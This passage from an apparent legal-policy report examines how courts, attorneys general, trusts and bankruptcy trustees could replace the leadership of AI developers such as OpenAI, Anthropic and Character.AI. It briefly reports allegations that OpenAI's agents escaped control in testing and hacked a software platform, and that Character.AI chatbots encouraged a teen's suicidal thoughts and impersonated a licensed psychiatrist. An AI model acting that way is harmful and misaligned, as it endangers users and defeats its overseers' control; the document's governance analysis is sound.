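California has the clearest statute for the first step. Section 5223 of its Corporations Code lets the attorney general ask a court to remove a charity's director for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, and the court can bar that person from re-election for a time. But the section was written for charities organized in California, and the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. California's main charity supervision law, which starts at section 12580 of the Government Code, covers out-of-state charities that operate or hold assets in the state. A petition published by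 the San Francisco Foundation cites court decisions to argue that the attorney general can protect OpenAI's charitable assets on that basis. Protecting assets is a smaller request than removing directors, and OpenAI would argue that Delaware law governs who sits on the board.

Delaware's statutes are harder to use for this. Under section 225(c) of its corporation law, the Court of Chancery can remove a director who has been convicted of a felony connected with their duties or has lost a case over disloyalty to the corporation. Only the corporation or one of its shareholders can apply for the removal, and the court must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is needed to prevent irreparable harm. The attorney general could still sue the Foundation's directors for breach of duty and ask for a court order directing their actions.

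Section 284 is more drastic and applies to ordinary companies as well as charities. It lets Delaware's attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for abusing or misusing its powers. The court can then appoint trustees or receivers to wind up the corporation's affairs. The corporation need not be insolvent, so Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both exposed in principle. However, the trustee or receiver would have to close the corporation down, and a judge would hesitate to order that for a company with millions of customers when an injunction might work. Section 284 could be more useful to an attorney general as a threat in negotiations.

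So far California has not relied mainly on charity law or the 2025 agreement. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not go to court to oppose the restructuring. He opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack, issued a subpoena in the autumn, and sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The complaint says OpenAI had admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

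The state is suing the Foundation as well as the company, but only for public nuisance and for violating the Unfair Competition Law. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. It could count many more violations if it treated misleading statements to the public separately.

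None of those requests would replace a director. The Unfair Competition Law, which the case already invokes, allows a judge to appoint a receiver, but Bonta would first need to win and then show that an injunction wasn't enough. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that a judge might order better monitoring of agents, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. That evidence might also show what the Foundation's directors knew, which an attorney general would need for a case under charity law.

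OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found. No court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But Anthropic has no charity above it for him to supervise.

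### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave part of its shareholders' voting power to a trust. The trustees hold Class T shares that let them elect and remove some of the directors. When Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, the trust could choose one of five directors and was due to choose a majority within about four years. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority in April 2026 with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis.

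The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although the company picked the first group. Christiano was a trustee until he left for a government post, so he has served as a guardian at both companies. The trustees can't order Anthropic to withhold a model, but they can replace directors who release one recklessly, which is slower and much less precise.

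The trust differs most from OpenAI's structure in who can enforce it. It is a purpose trust, meaning that the trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Under the trust agreement, the parties who can enforce it are Anthropic and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. But Anthropic is the company the trustees are meant to supervise, and the shareholders have money at risk if the trustees slow it down. If a member of the public thought the trustees were neglecting their duties, nobody would be obliged to listen. An attorney general might argue that a trust for humanity's benefit is charitable and therefore subject to state supervision, but that would be a new legal dispute, whereas OpenAI has conceded in writing that it is charitable and subject to such supervision.

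A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental design, and set the required majority to rise as the trust gained power. Enough shareholders acting together could therefore end the trustees' independence.

The November 2026 share sale probably makes an override harder to organize, because a few venture funds and technology companies can reach an agreement in a week of phone calls, while thousands of public shareholders mostly don't vote. But much depends on the charter in force after the listing, especially the size of the majority it requires and how many votes the founders and early investors hold. If they still hold most of the votes between them, the new shareholders will make little difference to whether an override passes.

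Listing has a clearer effect on who can sue. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, only shareholders can sue directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. They normally need to own 2 percent of the shares, but in a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. At the offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 Anthropic shares. A foundation or wealthy individual worried about safety could buy that many and sue, although Delaware judges give directors wide discretion over how they balance the two.

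| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it chooses | All | A majority |
| Power over a release | Its safety committee can halt one | None directly |
| What shareholders can do about it | Remove up to a third of the company's board a year, by a two-thirds vote | Change the trust by a large supermajority |
| Who can take the guardians to court | Attorneys general | Anthropic and qualifying shareholders |

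### How staff and investors reversed a dismissal

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's popular chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the formal power to do so because the nonprofit controlled the business completely. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. By November 22 Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

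Investors and employees had no vote in any of this, but they won because they could take the company's value elsewhere, which would have left the directors in charge of very little. The episode also had a lasting effect on the formal rules, and Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the restructuring effort back to it. In late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI adopted a more conventional for-profit structure, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*.

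The dismissal is an imperfect test because the directors handled it badly. They gave the staff almost no explanation and had no successor ready who could hold the company together. Guardians who published evidence of a serious safety failure might keep more of the staff's support. In September 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slowing frontier development, so the workforce might not always support management. A court-appointed officer would also be harder to force out than a volunteer director, because only the court could end the appointment.

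### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was one of its main early donors, sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave his money. Besides financial relief, he asked the federal court in California to remove both men from their positions and unwind the for-profit restructuring. Granting that request would have been the closest a judge has yet come to changing who runs a frontier developer.

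In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust or whether a court could remove them if they had. The ruling is a poor guide to an attorney general's chances, because an attorney general would sue on the public's behalf and could rely on recent events such as the Hugging Face attack. Musk also ran a competing AI company, which made it easy for OpenAI to portray the suit as an attack by a rival.

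The trial did produce useful evidence, including Kolter's account of the delayed models. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified there that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety". Under the agreement with the attorneys general, the Foundation is supposed to check whether the company does so.

### When Delaware appoints a custodian

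If no charity or trust will act, a shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to intervene. The case of TransPerfect, the translation business mentioned earlier, shows how far the court will go with a solvent company. Elizabeth Elting owned half of the shares, Philip Shawe owned 49 percent and his mother owned 1 percent, so neither side could outvote the other. Elting and Shawe were also the only directors. They fought over pay, hiring and distributions of profit, and the court found that their feud threatened irreparable injury to the business.

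The court appointed a lawyer, Robert Pincus, as custodian. He served as a third director who could break ties, with instructions to sell the company. Shawe argued that Delaware law did not allow a judge to force the sale of a solvent company over a shareholder's objection, but the state's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2017. Pincus then ran an auction, which Shawe won with a bid that valued the company at about $770 million. Elting received cash for her half, leaving Shawe with the whole company.

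The outcome made sense for a dispute between owners, because each got either the business or a fair price. It would be odd in a safety case, because the highest bidder might be the people who had made the developer unsafe, and a custodian whose job is to get the best price would have trouble turning them away.

Neither developer is likely to deadlock. The OpenAI Foundation could break a tie among OpenAI's directors at any time by removing one, and Anthropic's trust controls a majority of board seats. The statute's one further ground applies to a company that has abandoned its business without winding itself up, and neither developer is close to that.

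Separately from the custodian and insolvency statutes, the Court of Chancery has long had the power to appoint a receiver for a solvent company in extreme cases. The applicant has to show that fraud or gross mismanagement has put the company itself in imminent danger of great loss, and that there is no other way to prevent it. A judge would want much stronger evidence than a series of near misses at a company whose value keeps rising, even if a shareholder argued that reckless testing could ruin the developer through lawsuits.

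### Whether guardians help

The argument for guardians follows from the earlier example, in which shareholders with 70 at stake would refuse to spend 2 on a safeguard that prevents an expected harm of 10 to other people. A guardian with no shares and a duty to the public would buy the safeguard. It could also use inside information to act before the harm occurred, without proving anything to a judge.

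That works less well for the OpenAI Foundation because it is a large shareholder. With 26 percent of the shares in the example, its share of the safeguard's cost would be 0.52 and its share of the expected loss avoided only 0.18, so it would have the same financial incentive as other investors to reject the safeguard. Its actual stake was worth $167 billion in late 2026, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It will also receive more shares if the company's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when caution would be better. The Foundation's directors would have to put the mission ahead of the money that funds their grants, a conflict Anthropic's trustees don't have.

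Critics of guardians argue that they can hurt both investors and the mission, and that nobody can vote them out when they are wrong. Investors who expect an unaccountable board to block profitable products will pay less for shares. The company then has less money for computing and research, including safety research, and may fall behind a competitor that has no guardian. If the mission depends on a careful developer being at the frontier, a guardian who weakens that developer harms the mission.

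The part about investors looks weaker after Anthropic's offering, because investors bought the shares with the trust in place. They may have decided that the trustees were good for the business, or they may have assumed that the trustees would never seriously interfere. In the second case, we can't infer from the share price what a real intervention would cost. OpenAI's investors took the risk of interference seriously enough in 2024 to make their money conditional on a new structure.

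A guardian can restrain only its own company, so the point about competitors is harder to answer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he hoped all frontier companies would strengthen their oversight. He also said that outsiders should judge developers by behavior they can verify. The public can't yet verify whether OpenAI's safety committee would stop a model that the company needed to release, and Anthropic's trustees have never publicly removed a director.

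## The trustee in US Chapter 11 bankruptcy

Under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, a company keeps operating while a court supervises its reorganization. The law expressly allows a federal judge to replace the company's managers with an outside trustee, without the consent of any charity or trust that controls the company. But Congress wrote Chapter 11 for companies in financial trouble, and most of its protections are for people with a financial claim.

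### Filing a case

A board can put its company into Chapter 11 by filing a voluntary petition. In an involuntary case, creditors file against the company's wishes. Usually three creditors must join, with unsecured claims totaling at least $21,050. The claims can't be in genuine dispute or depend on a future event, so someone awaiting trial in an injury suit against an AI developer probably could not take part. If the company contests the petition, the creditors must show either that it generally isn't paying its debts on time or that a custodian, receiver or trustee took charge of it in the 120 days before the filing.

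*Reorganization By Force* (Mayer, 2026) estimates that companies filed 32,087 voluntary Chapter 11 cases between 2019 and 2023, and that creditors filed 278 involuntary ones.

Either kind of petition triggers the automatic stay, which stops creditors from suing the company or seizing its property without the court's permission. Under the police-power exception, governments can still enforce safety laws, though they generally can't collect money.

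A company's managers normally remain in charge during Chapter 11, and the company is called a debtor in possession. Section 1107 of Title 11 of the U.S. Code gives it nearly all of a trustee's powers but does not require it to investigate itself. According to Mayer, Congress chose this arrangement in 1978 because it thought financial trouble often came from industry downturns and honest mistakes. An unsafe AI developer that went bankrupt would therefore normally start the case with the same people in charge.

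### When a judge appoints a trustee

Section 1104 of the U.S. Code requires the judge to appoint a trustee in two situations, if a suitable party asks before the court approves a plan:

- There is cause, which includes "fraud, dishonesty, incompetence, or gross mismanagement" by the current management, before or after the filing.
- A trustee would serve the interests of creditors, shareholders and the estate, meaning the company's property during the bankruptcy.

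The request for a trustee often comes from a creditor. It can also come from the United States trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases and, despite the title, does not run companies. This official must request a trustee if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the directors or top executives took part in fraud, dishonesty or crime while running the company. Mondaq reports that a federal appeals court has also upheld a judge's decision to appoint a trustee without any request.

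Justia's *Appointment or Election of a Case Trustee in Chapter 11* calls trustee appointments rare, and court rulings listed by the American Bankruptcy Institute describe them as an "extraordinary remedy". Judges still make them. Case summaries in the Institute's *§ 1104* include a July 2025 appointment in Nebraska for gross misconduct and mismanagement, and one in Illinois because creditors had lost confidence in a vineyard company's ability to handle its own case.

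A company can sometimes avoid a trustee by changing its managers first, because the statute refers to current management. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, handed control to John Ray, a restructuring specialist, just before the bankruptcy filing. Ray ran the company throughout the case, and the court never appointed a trustee. An AI developer could also avoid a trustee by handing control to an outsider, but its own leaders would choose that person.

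If the judge orders a trustee, the United States trustee selects a disinterested person, subject to the court's approval. Within 30 days of the order, a creditor or other interested party can instead demand that the creditors elect the trustee. Creditors would look for someone likely to get them paid.

The judge can also appoint an examiner, who investigates and reports while the managers stay in place. In its report on the 1978 law, the House committee preferred an examiner wherever one would protect people as well as a trustee could. The judge must appoint an examiner if anyone with standing asks for one and the company has more than $5 million in fixed unsecured debts, not counting trade bills, taxes and debts to insiders. An appeals court confirmed this in the FTX case in 2024. At a large AI developer, an examiner would be much easier to obtain than a trustee, and a damning report could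 supply the evidence for replacing the managers.

### Whether a safety failure is gross mismanagement

The statute does not define gross mismanagement or limit it to financial matters. If a bankrupt developer had ignored its staff's warnings about a model that went on to cause a billion dollars of damage, creditors could argue that the managers had burdened the company with enormous claims and might do so again. A judge could accept that argument without taking a view on AI policy, because it is an ordinary argument about protecting the estate.

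A near miss would be a weaker basis. Judges defer to decisions that managers make in good faith and on reasonable information, even at an insolvent company. Releasing a model after only modest testing, in order to beat a competitor, may look like such a decision and may even increase what creditors recover. Mayer does not count mistakes or poor judgment as signs that management is too dysfunctional to run a company. His examples of what would qualify are management-wide fraud and repeated, egregious breaches of duty. The second ground in section 1104 doesn't help much either, because it mentions the interests of creditors, shareholders and the estate but not those of the public.

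Lying about safety would be easier to act on than recklessness, because Section 1104 lists dishonesty separately and the United States trustee has to respond to reasonable suspicions of it. A bankrupt developer that lied to California's regulators about catastrophic risk could therefore lose control of its business, even though SB 53 punishes such lies only with a fine.

A safety regulator might have trouble asking the court for a trustee itself. Section 1109 of the Bankruptcy Code gives a non-exhaustive list of parties who may be heard, including the company, creditors, shareholders and their committees. It lets the Securities and Exchange Commission speak in a case but not appeal. An AI regulator would count as a creditor if the company owed it a fine. Otherwise it would have to convince the judge that it belonged on the list, or persuade the United States trustee to make the request.

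Chapter 11 has a separate subchapter for railroads, which requires the trustee and the court to consider the public interest in major decisions such as abandoning a line (U.S. Code, 2024). Every bankrupt railroad gets a trustee, whom the United States trustee chooses from five candidates proposed by the Secretary of Transportation. Congress could write similar rules for frontier developers, with an AI official proposing the candidates, but the rules would help only once a developer was in bankruptcy.

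### What the trustee can do

Under section 1108, the trustee may operate the business unless the court orders otherwise. Section 1106 requires the trustee to investigate the company's conduct and finances and whether the business should continue. The trustee must report any fraud or mismanagement, and then file a plan as soon as practicable, explain why there won't be one, or recommend liquidation or dismissal. The trustee needs the court's approval for transactions outside the ordinary course of business. A trustee who wanted to withdraw a developer's most profitable model would probably seek approval first, since creditors would object.

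The trustee also controls the company's legal privilege, its right to keep communications with its lawyers confidential. The Supreme Court established this in *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985), after a failed commodities broker's former lawyer refused to answer a regulator's questions and the trustee gave up the privilege on the company's behalf. The Court held that the former managers could not prevent this, even for conversations from before the bankruptcy. The broker was in liquidation, but a Chapter 11 trustee who replaces management has the same power. At an AI developer, the trustee could give regulators the legal advice that executives received before releasing a dangerous model and would almost certainly have withheld.

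A bankruptcy trustee must still obey state law. Section 959(b) of title 28 of the U.S. Code requires trustees and debtors in possession to manage property as state law would require of its owner. A trustee running a Californian developer would therefore have to follow SB 53, even if ignoring it would save money.

Trustees can normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. In *Midlantic* (1986), a case about sites contaminated with toxic waste oil, the Supreme Court limited this power where state laws protect the public from identified hazards. A court might apply the same reasoning to a trustee who wanted to stop paying to secure a dangerous model, if a state law required that protection.

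These rules set a minimum, and a trustee has little financial reason to exceed it. Section 326 of the Bankruptcy Code caps a trustee's pay at a percentage of the money paid out in the case (3 percent on large sums). The trustee gains from finding a buyer for the business, but not from spending more on testing than the law requires.

Under section 1105, the judge may remove the trustee and return control to the company's own management at any time before approving a plan, after a request and a hearing. The House committee expected judges to do this when new evidence showed that the trustee was no longer needed. Section 1105 does not list conditions the company must meet, so a judge in a safety case would have to decide what evidence of reform was enough.

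### Who may propose a plan

A plan sets out what each group receives and who will own and run the company afterwards. For the first 120 days after the court formally accepts a case, only the company may file a plan, a right known as exclusivity. A company that files within that time gets another 60 days to have its plan accepted, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania. The judge can shorten these periods or extend them, up to 18 months for filing and 20 months for acceptance.

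Creditors cannot end exclusivity just by preparing a better offer. In March 2022, creditors of PWM Property Management had a rival plan ready, but the judge extended the company's exclusivity by another 120 days, according to the National Law Review. Managers who want to keep control can therefore delay creditors for a year or more.

Appointing a trustee immediately ends the debtor's exclusive right to file a plan. Section 1121, as reproduced by FindLaw, then allows any party in interest to file one, including the trustee, a creditor, a shareholder or an official committee. Justia's *Who Can File a Chapter 11 Plan* notes that the United States trustee may not file one.

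This gives people outside management a chance to redesign the company, as bondholders and fire victims tried to do in PG&E's bankruptcy. An investor who thought a bankrupt developer's carelessness was destroying its value could buy some of its debt and propose a new board and stricter testing. The people most likely to design a good safety program, such as independent researchers or a regulator's technical staff, often have no claim on the company, so they would need to work with someone who does.

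### How creditors and shareholders vote

The plan divides claims and shares into classes, which vote separately. A class of creditors accepts the plan if its supporters hold at least two-thirds of the amount voted and more than half the number of claims voted. A class of shareholders needs only the two-thirds by amount, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 11, Bankruptcy*. A class whose rights stay the same counts as accepting, and one that receives nothing counts as rejecting.

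In a class of four creditors owed 40, 30, 20 and 10, all of whom vote, suppose only the two largest support the plan. They are owed 70 percent of the money but are only half of the voters, so the class rejects the plan. The class would accept it if the creditor owed 10 also voted in favor.

The judge then decides whether to approve, or confirm, the plan. Section 1129 of the U.S. Code contains a long list of requirements. These matter most here:

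- The proposer must act in good faith and name the future directors and officers. Their appointment must be consistent with public policy and with the interests of creditors and shareholders.
- If the plan changes the rights of any class of creditors, at least one such class must accept it without counting the votes of insiders.
- The plan must be feasible, meaning that the company is unlikely to need liquidation or another reorganization afterwards.
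- Anyone in an affected class who has not accepted the plan must receive at least as much as in a liquidation.

A judge can sometimes confirm a plan over the objection of a whole class, which is called a cramdown. Zide, Shifer and Sieck (2022), in *Numerosity Unwound*, describe the standards for a cramdown as stringent. The best known is absolute priority, which means that if a class of unsecured creditors rejects the plan, nobody ranking below it can receive anything for their old claims or shares until that class is paid in full.

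Two of these requirements give a judge some room to consider safety. A plan is not feasible if its revenue depends on a model that regulators are likely to withdraw. The public policy test could justify rejecting a plan that brought back a chief executive who had concealed test results. But a judge who rejects a plan still has to wait for somebody to file a better one. If several plans meet the requirements, the judge must consider which of them creditors and shareholders prefer.

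### Dividing a company worth 80, and one worth 300

A hypothetical company is worth 80 as a working business but only 55 if sold in pieces. It owes 100, made up of a bank loan of 40 secured by its property and 60 in unsecured debt. The following table, which leaves out interest and legal fees, also shows a second company that has the same debts but is worth 300.

| | Worth 80, liquidated for 55 | Worth 80, reorganized | Worth 300, reorganized |
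|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, owed 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Unsecured creditors, owed 60 | 15 | 40 | 60 |
| Shareholders | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Unsecured creditors recover about 67 cents on the dollar in the reorganization worth 80, compared with 25 cents in a liquidation. In the reorganization, they typically receive new shares instead of cash, which makes them the owners.

Now suppose the managers propose giving the unsecured creditors 30 and letting the old shareholders keep 10. The bank agrees to later repayment and votes in favor. If the unsecured class also accepts, perhaps to avoid a long fight, the judge can confirm the plan, because even the creditors who voted no get 50 cents on the dollar rather than the 25 they would get in a liquidation. If the class rejects it, the absolute priority rule blocks the plan, because shareholders would receive something before the unsecured creditors are paid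 in full.

At the company worth 300, the creditors get the 100 they are owed and the shareholders keep 200. According to the notes to section 1129, no senior class may receive more than 100 percent of its claims when a class below it objects.

The liquidation floor also protects shareholders of the company worth 300. Suppose a plan rewrote the charter to give a public trust control over every product release, and this reduced the company's value to 230, leaving the shareholders with 130. If a buyer in a liquidation would have paid 260 for the business without those restrictions, the shareholders would have received 160, so a single dissenter could block the plan. The result would change if a statute already required outside control of releases, because any buyer would also be bound by it and would offer less. Chapter 11 is therefore better suited to carrying out safety duties that come from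 another law than to creating new ones at the shareholders' expense.

### Why a solvent company may be turned away

The Bankruptcy Code does not require a company to be insolvent before it files voluntarily. Judges can dismiss a case for cause, however, and many courts treat a lack of good faith as cause.

The leading recent example is LTL Management, a subsidiary that Johnson & Johnson created in 2021 to take over its liability to people who said its talc products had given them cancer. Johnson & Johnson put LTL into Chapter 11 two days later, although LTL had the right to draw roughly $61.5 billion from its parent companies to pay the claims. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware ordered the case dismissed because LTL was not in financial distress. The court held that distress must be immediate as well as apparent, and that the possibility of running out of money someday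 was not enough.

Solvent companies can still qualify for Chapter 11 if the threat they face is large and close. Texaco, an oil company with far more assets than debts, filed in 1987 after its competitor Pennzoil won a judgment of over $10 billion against it. Texaco settled for $3 billion, and its shareholders kept the company. Courts also differ by region. Judges in North Carolina have allowed Bestwall, a Georgia-Pacific subsidiary facing asbestos claims, to stay in bankruptcy even though its parent company can fund the claims.

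An AI developer with plenty of cash and a poor safety record would probably fail the test that LTL failed. Its board would also be unlikely to file, because filing would put its managers under a court's supervision.

Congress could relax the good-faith requirement to let unsafe but solvent developers enter Chapter 11. But the requirement protects injured people from rich defendants who would use the automatic stay to halt the lawsuits against them. Relaxing it for all companies would help those like LTL as much as the public, so any exception for AI safety would have to be narrow.

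### The argument for forcing a company into Chapter 11

Creditors might file for Chapter 11 if the board won't. Mayer argues that involuntary Chapter 11 is valuable when a company has both financial trouble and managers who can't run it. He thinks fixing these problems one at a time wastes the value that a rescue is supposed to save. His examples include Applied Cleantech, a wastewater technology company whose board split three against three. Delaware's Court of Chancery appointed a custodian to break the deadlock, but the company ended up in liquidation. It had valued its intellectual property at $60 million, but the bids did not cover the cost of selling it. Mayer argues that a bankruptcy court could have installed a trustee, stopped creditors from taking assets and arranged new loans in one proceeding.

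One example of a trustee running a company is the case of Epic! Creations. Epic and two other American education companies had guaranteed a $1.2 billion loan to an affiliate of their Indian parent, BYJU's. After the affiliate defaulted, lenders found evidence that BYJU's was draining the three companies, and in June 2024 they filed an involuntary bankruptcy petition against them. The companies ignored court orders to hand over information, so in September the judge placed them in Chapter 11 and put a trustee in charge. She paid employees, borrowed $3.25 million, and regained control of the accounts through which the companies sold their apps. She sold Epic for $95.1 million and a second company, Neuron Fuel, for $2.3 million, but found no buyer for the third.

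The case also shows how hard it can be to take over a digital business from people who resist. Outsiders who had received company assets refused to return several Google accounts, even after the judge fined them $25,000 a day. The trustee's lawyers had been awarded almost $8.6 million by June 2025, close to 9 percent of the sale proceeds. A trustee at an AI developer would similarly need passwords, cloud accounts and cooperative engineers to make much use of the legal power to run the company, and a copied model would be harder to recover than an account.

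Creditors who expect payment have little reason to file an involuntary petition. Mayer quotes two practitioners who called it "probably the world's worst debt collection device", because it turns one creditor's claim into a proceeding shared with all the other creditors. Petitioners who act in bad faith can also owe punitive damages.

Creditors might be able to file an involuntary petition even if the developer were paying its debts. If a court appointed a receiver over a solvent developer because it kept disobeying safety orders, the 120-day rule would give creditors a separate ground for the petition. They would still need a motive, though, and Mayer notes that judges have dismissed involuntary cases whose only purpose was to resolve a management problem.

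Mayer's proposed reforms would not remove that obstacle. He would let anyone with 10 percent of a company's debt or shares file a petition, and have the company pay successful petitioners' legal costs. But petitioners would have to prove both financial distress and managerial distress, meaning leadership that is deadlocked, absent or otherwise unable to govern. A rich developer whose united board chose to ignore safety would meet neither condition. Mayer considers the objection that capable managers can also destroy value, for example by gambling with money that really belongs to creditors. He answers that courts usually can't tell a reckless gamble from a sensible risk quickly or cheaply enough to justify taking over.

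That answer is less convincing where a statute sets a clear safety duty, since a judge can decide whether managers broke it without working out which strategy would make the most money. Even so, few people could use his proposal against a leading developer, because 10 percent of Anthropic's shares were worth about $110 billion at its offering price.

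## Character.AI's bankruptcy in 2026

Character.AI is an app where people talk with AI characters, including cartoon heroes, celebrities and supposed therapists. Its developer, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, while several families and two states were pursuing it over harm to users. The case is probably the closest example so far of an AI company losing its business after safety failures, although no outside trustee took over.

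Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. Google later hired both as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026). BetaKit reports that after the deal, the company stopped trying to build its own foundation models, the large general models that chatbots run on. It was therefore not a frontier developer when it failed.

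### The lawsuits and the losses

The first prominent lawsuit against Character.AI came in 2024 from the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. At least seven families had sued by late October 2026 (Smalley, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, 2026). The company had reached preliminary settlements with five families by its first bankruptcy hearing (CNA, *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*).

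Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders in January 2026, seeking money and an injunction and alleging that they had put engagement ahead of children's safety. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action to stop chatbots from posing as licensed doctors. One chatbot posing as a psychiatrist had given a user a false license number. Other states were investigating and had failed to agree on terms with the company before it filed for bankruptcy.

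Even without these cases, the company was losing a lot of money. According to BetaKit, it spent $18.5 million a month on operations in 2025, mostly on computing, and its revenue that December was $2.8 million. Computing alone cost more than three times that revenue. By the time it filed for bankruptcy, it had reduced its losses to between $8 million and $9 million a month.

The lawsuits made a rescue harder. Before the filing, the company's investment banker approached 28 potential buyers, who liked the product and its users but saw the litigation and regulatory problems as a serious obstacle, according to the National Law Review. The banker was trying to arrange a sale free of those problems and so had a reason to emphasize them. Still, Disney also insisted on buying through bankruptcy because of the legal risks and the company's shrinking cash, according to court filings cited in Mathur's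 *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy*. Safety failures were one cause of the collapse, but the company was already in serious financial trouble.

### Who stayed in charge

The board chose to file for bankruptcy, and the company's managers stayed in charge. The chief executive was Colin Adams, whose predecessor, Karandeep Anand, had left for Disney the month before. There are no public reports that anyone asked the judge, Brendan Shannon, for a trustee or an examiner. Creditors probably had little to gain from a trustee, who would have needed weeks to learn the business while it ran out of money.

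By then Disney had hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. It offered the company $20 million to license some of its technology. Creditors would have a claim on the $20 million but not on the employees' pay. The attorneys general complained that the hiring had hurt other bidders' chances.

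Disney then lent staff back under an agreement to keep the app running. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) dates the agreement to September 18, more than three weeks before the filing. A trustee appointed in October would have had legal authority over the company but depended on Disney for most of the people who understood it.

The managers chose to sell the company's assets under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code instead of proposing a plan first. The judge must approve such a sale, but creditors don't vote on it as they would on a plan. The buyer also doesn't have to pass a public policy test like the one for directors named in a plan.

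The sale went through these steps:

1. On November 4 the judge approved the bidding rules over objections from the states and the United States trustee. He did not approve the releases from legal liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, but he could consider them later.
2. The company then chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the opening bidder for the app, at $10 million. According to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*, this bidder had existed for one day, and the company asked to keep its backer's identity confidential.
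3. The backer turned out to be an investment fund called Octave. The judge accepted the bidder on November 24, after that disclosure.
4. At the auction in early December, Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and models with $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration that brought the bid above $32 million. Disney won its license for $20 million.

As of December 3, the judge had not approved either sale. A hearing was scheduled for December 7 and 8, but the attorneys general and the court's privacy adviser had asked him to postpone it by a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

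The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. When it filed, the company estimated its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026). The buyer will take over some obligations, but legal fees will come out of the proceeds, so creditors will probably lose money and shareholders will probably get nothing. If the sale closes, the buyer will own the app and the old owners will not regain control of it.

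### What the attorneys general asked for

Two days after the filing, a coalition of about 40 attorneys general gave the court a list of safeguards that they wanted any buyer to accept. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the main ones:

- check users' ages by some method other than asking for a birthdate;
- limit open-ended chats with minors;
- remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers;
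- provide safeguards for users in crisis;
- let all users delete their data before a sale;
- use chats to train models only as far as users or their parents have validly agreed.

Abigail Ryan, the states' lawyer, told the judge that the states would work with buyers on safeguards but did not want the past to "start over with a new purchaser". This was the closest anyone in the case came to proposing a safer company, but the states had no power to run the business.

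The judge gave them part of what they wanted by ordering the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who reviews a proposed sale of personal data and advises the court. The ombudsman is less involved with the company's conduct than an ordinary monitor and cannot change how the chatbots behave. The United States trustee had also asked for an ombudsman, partly because the chatbot told users that their conversations were confidential, while the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer their data in a sale.

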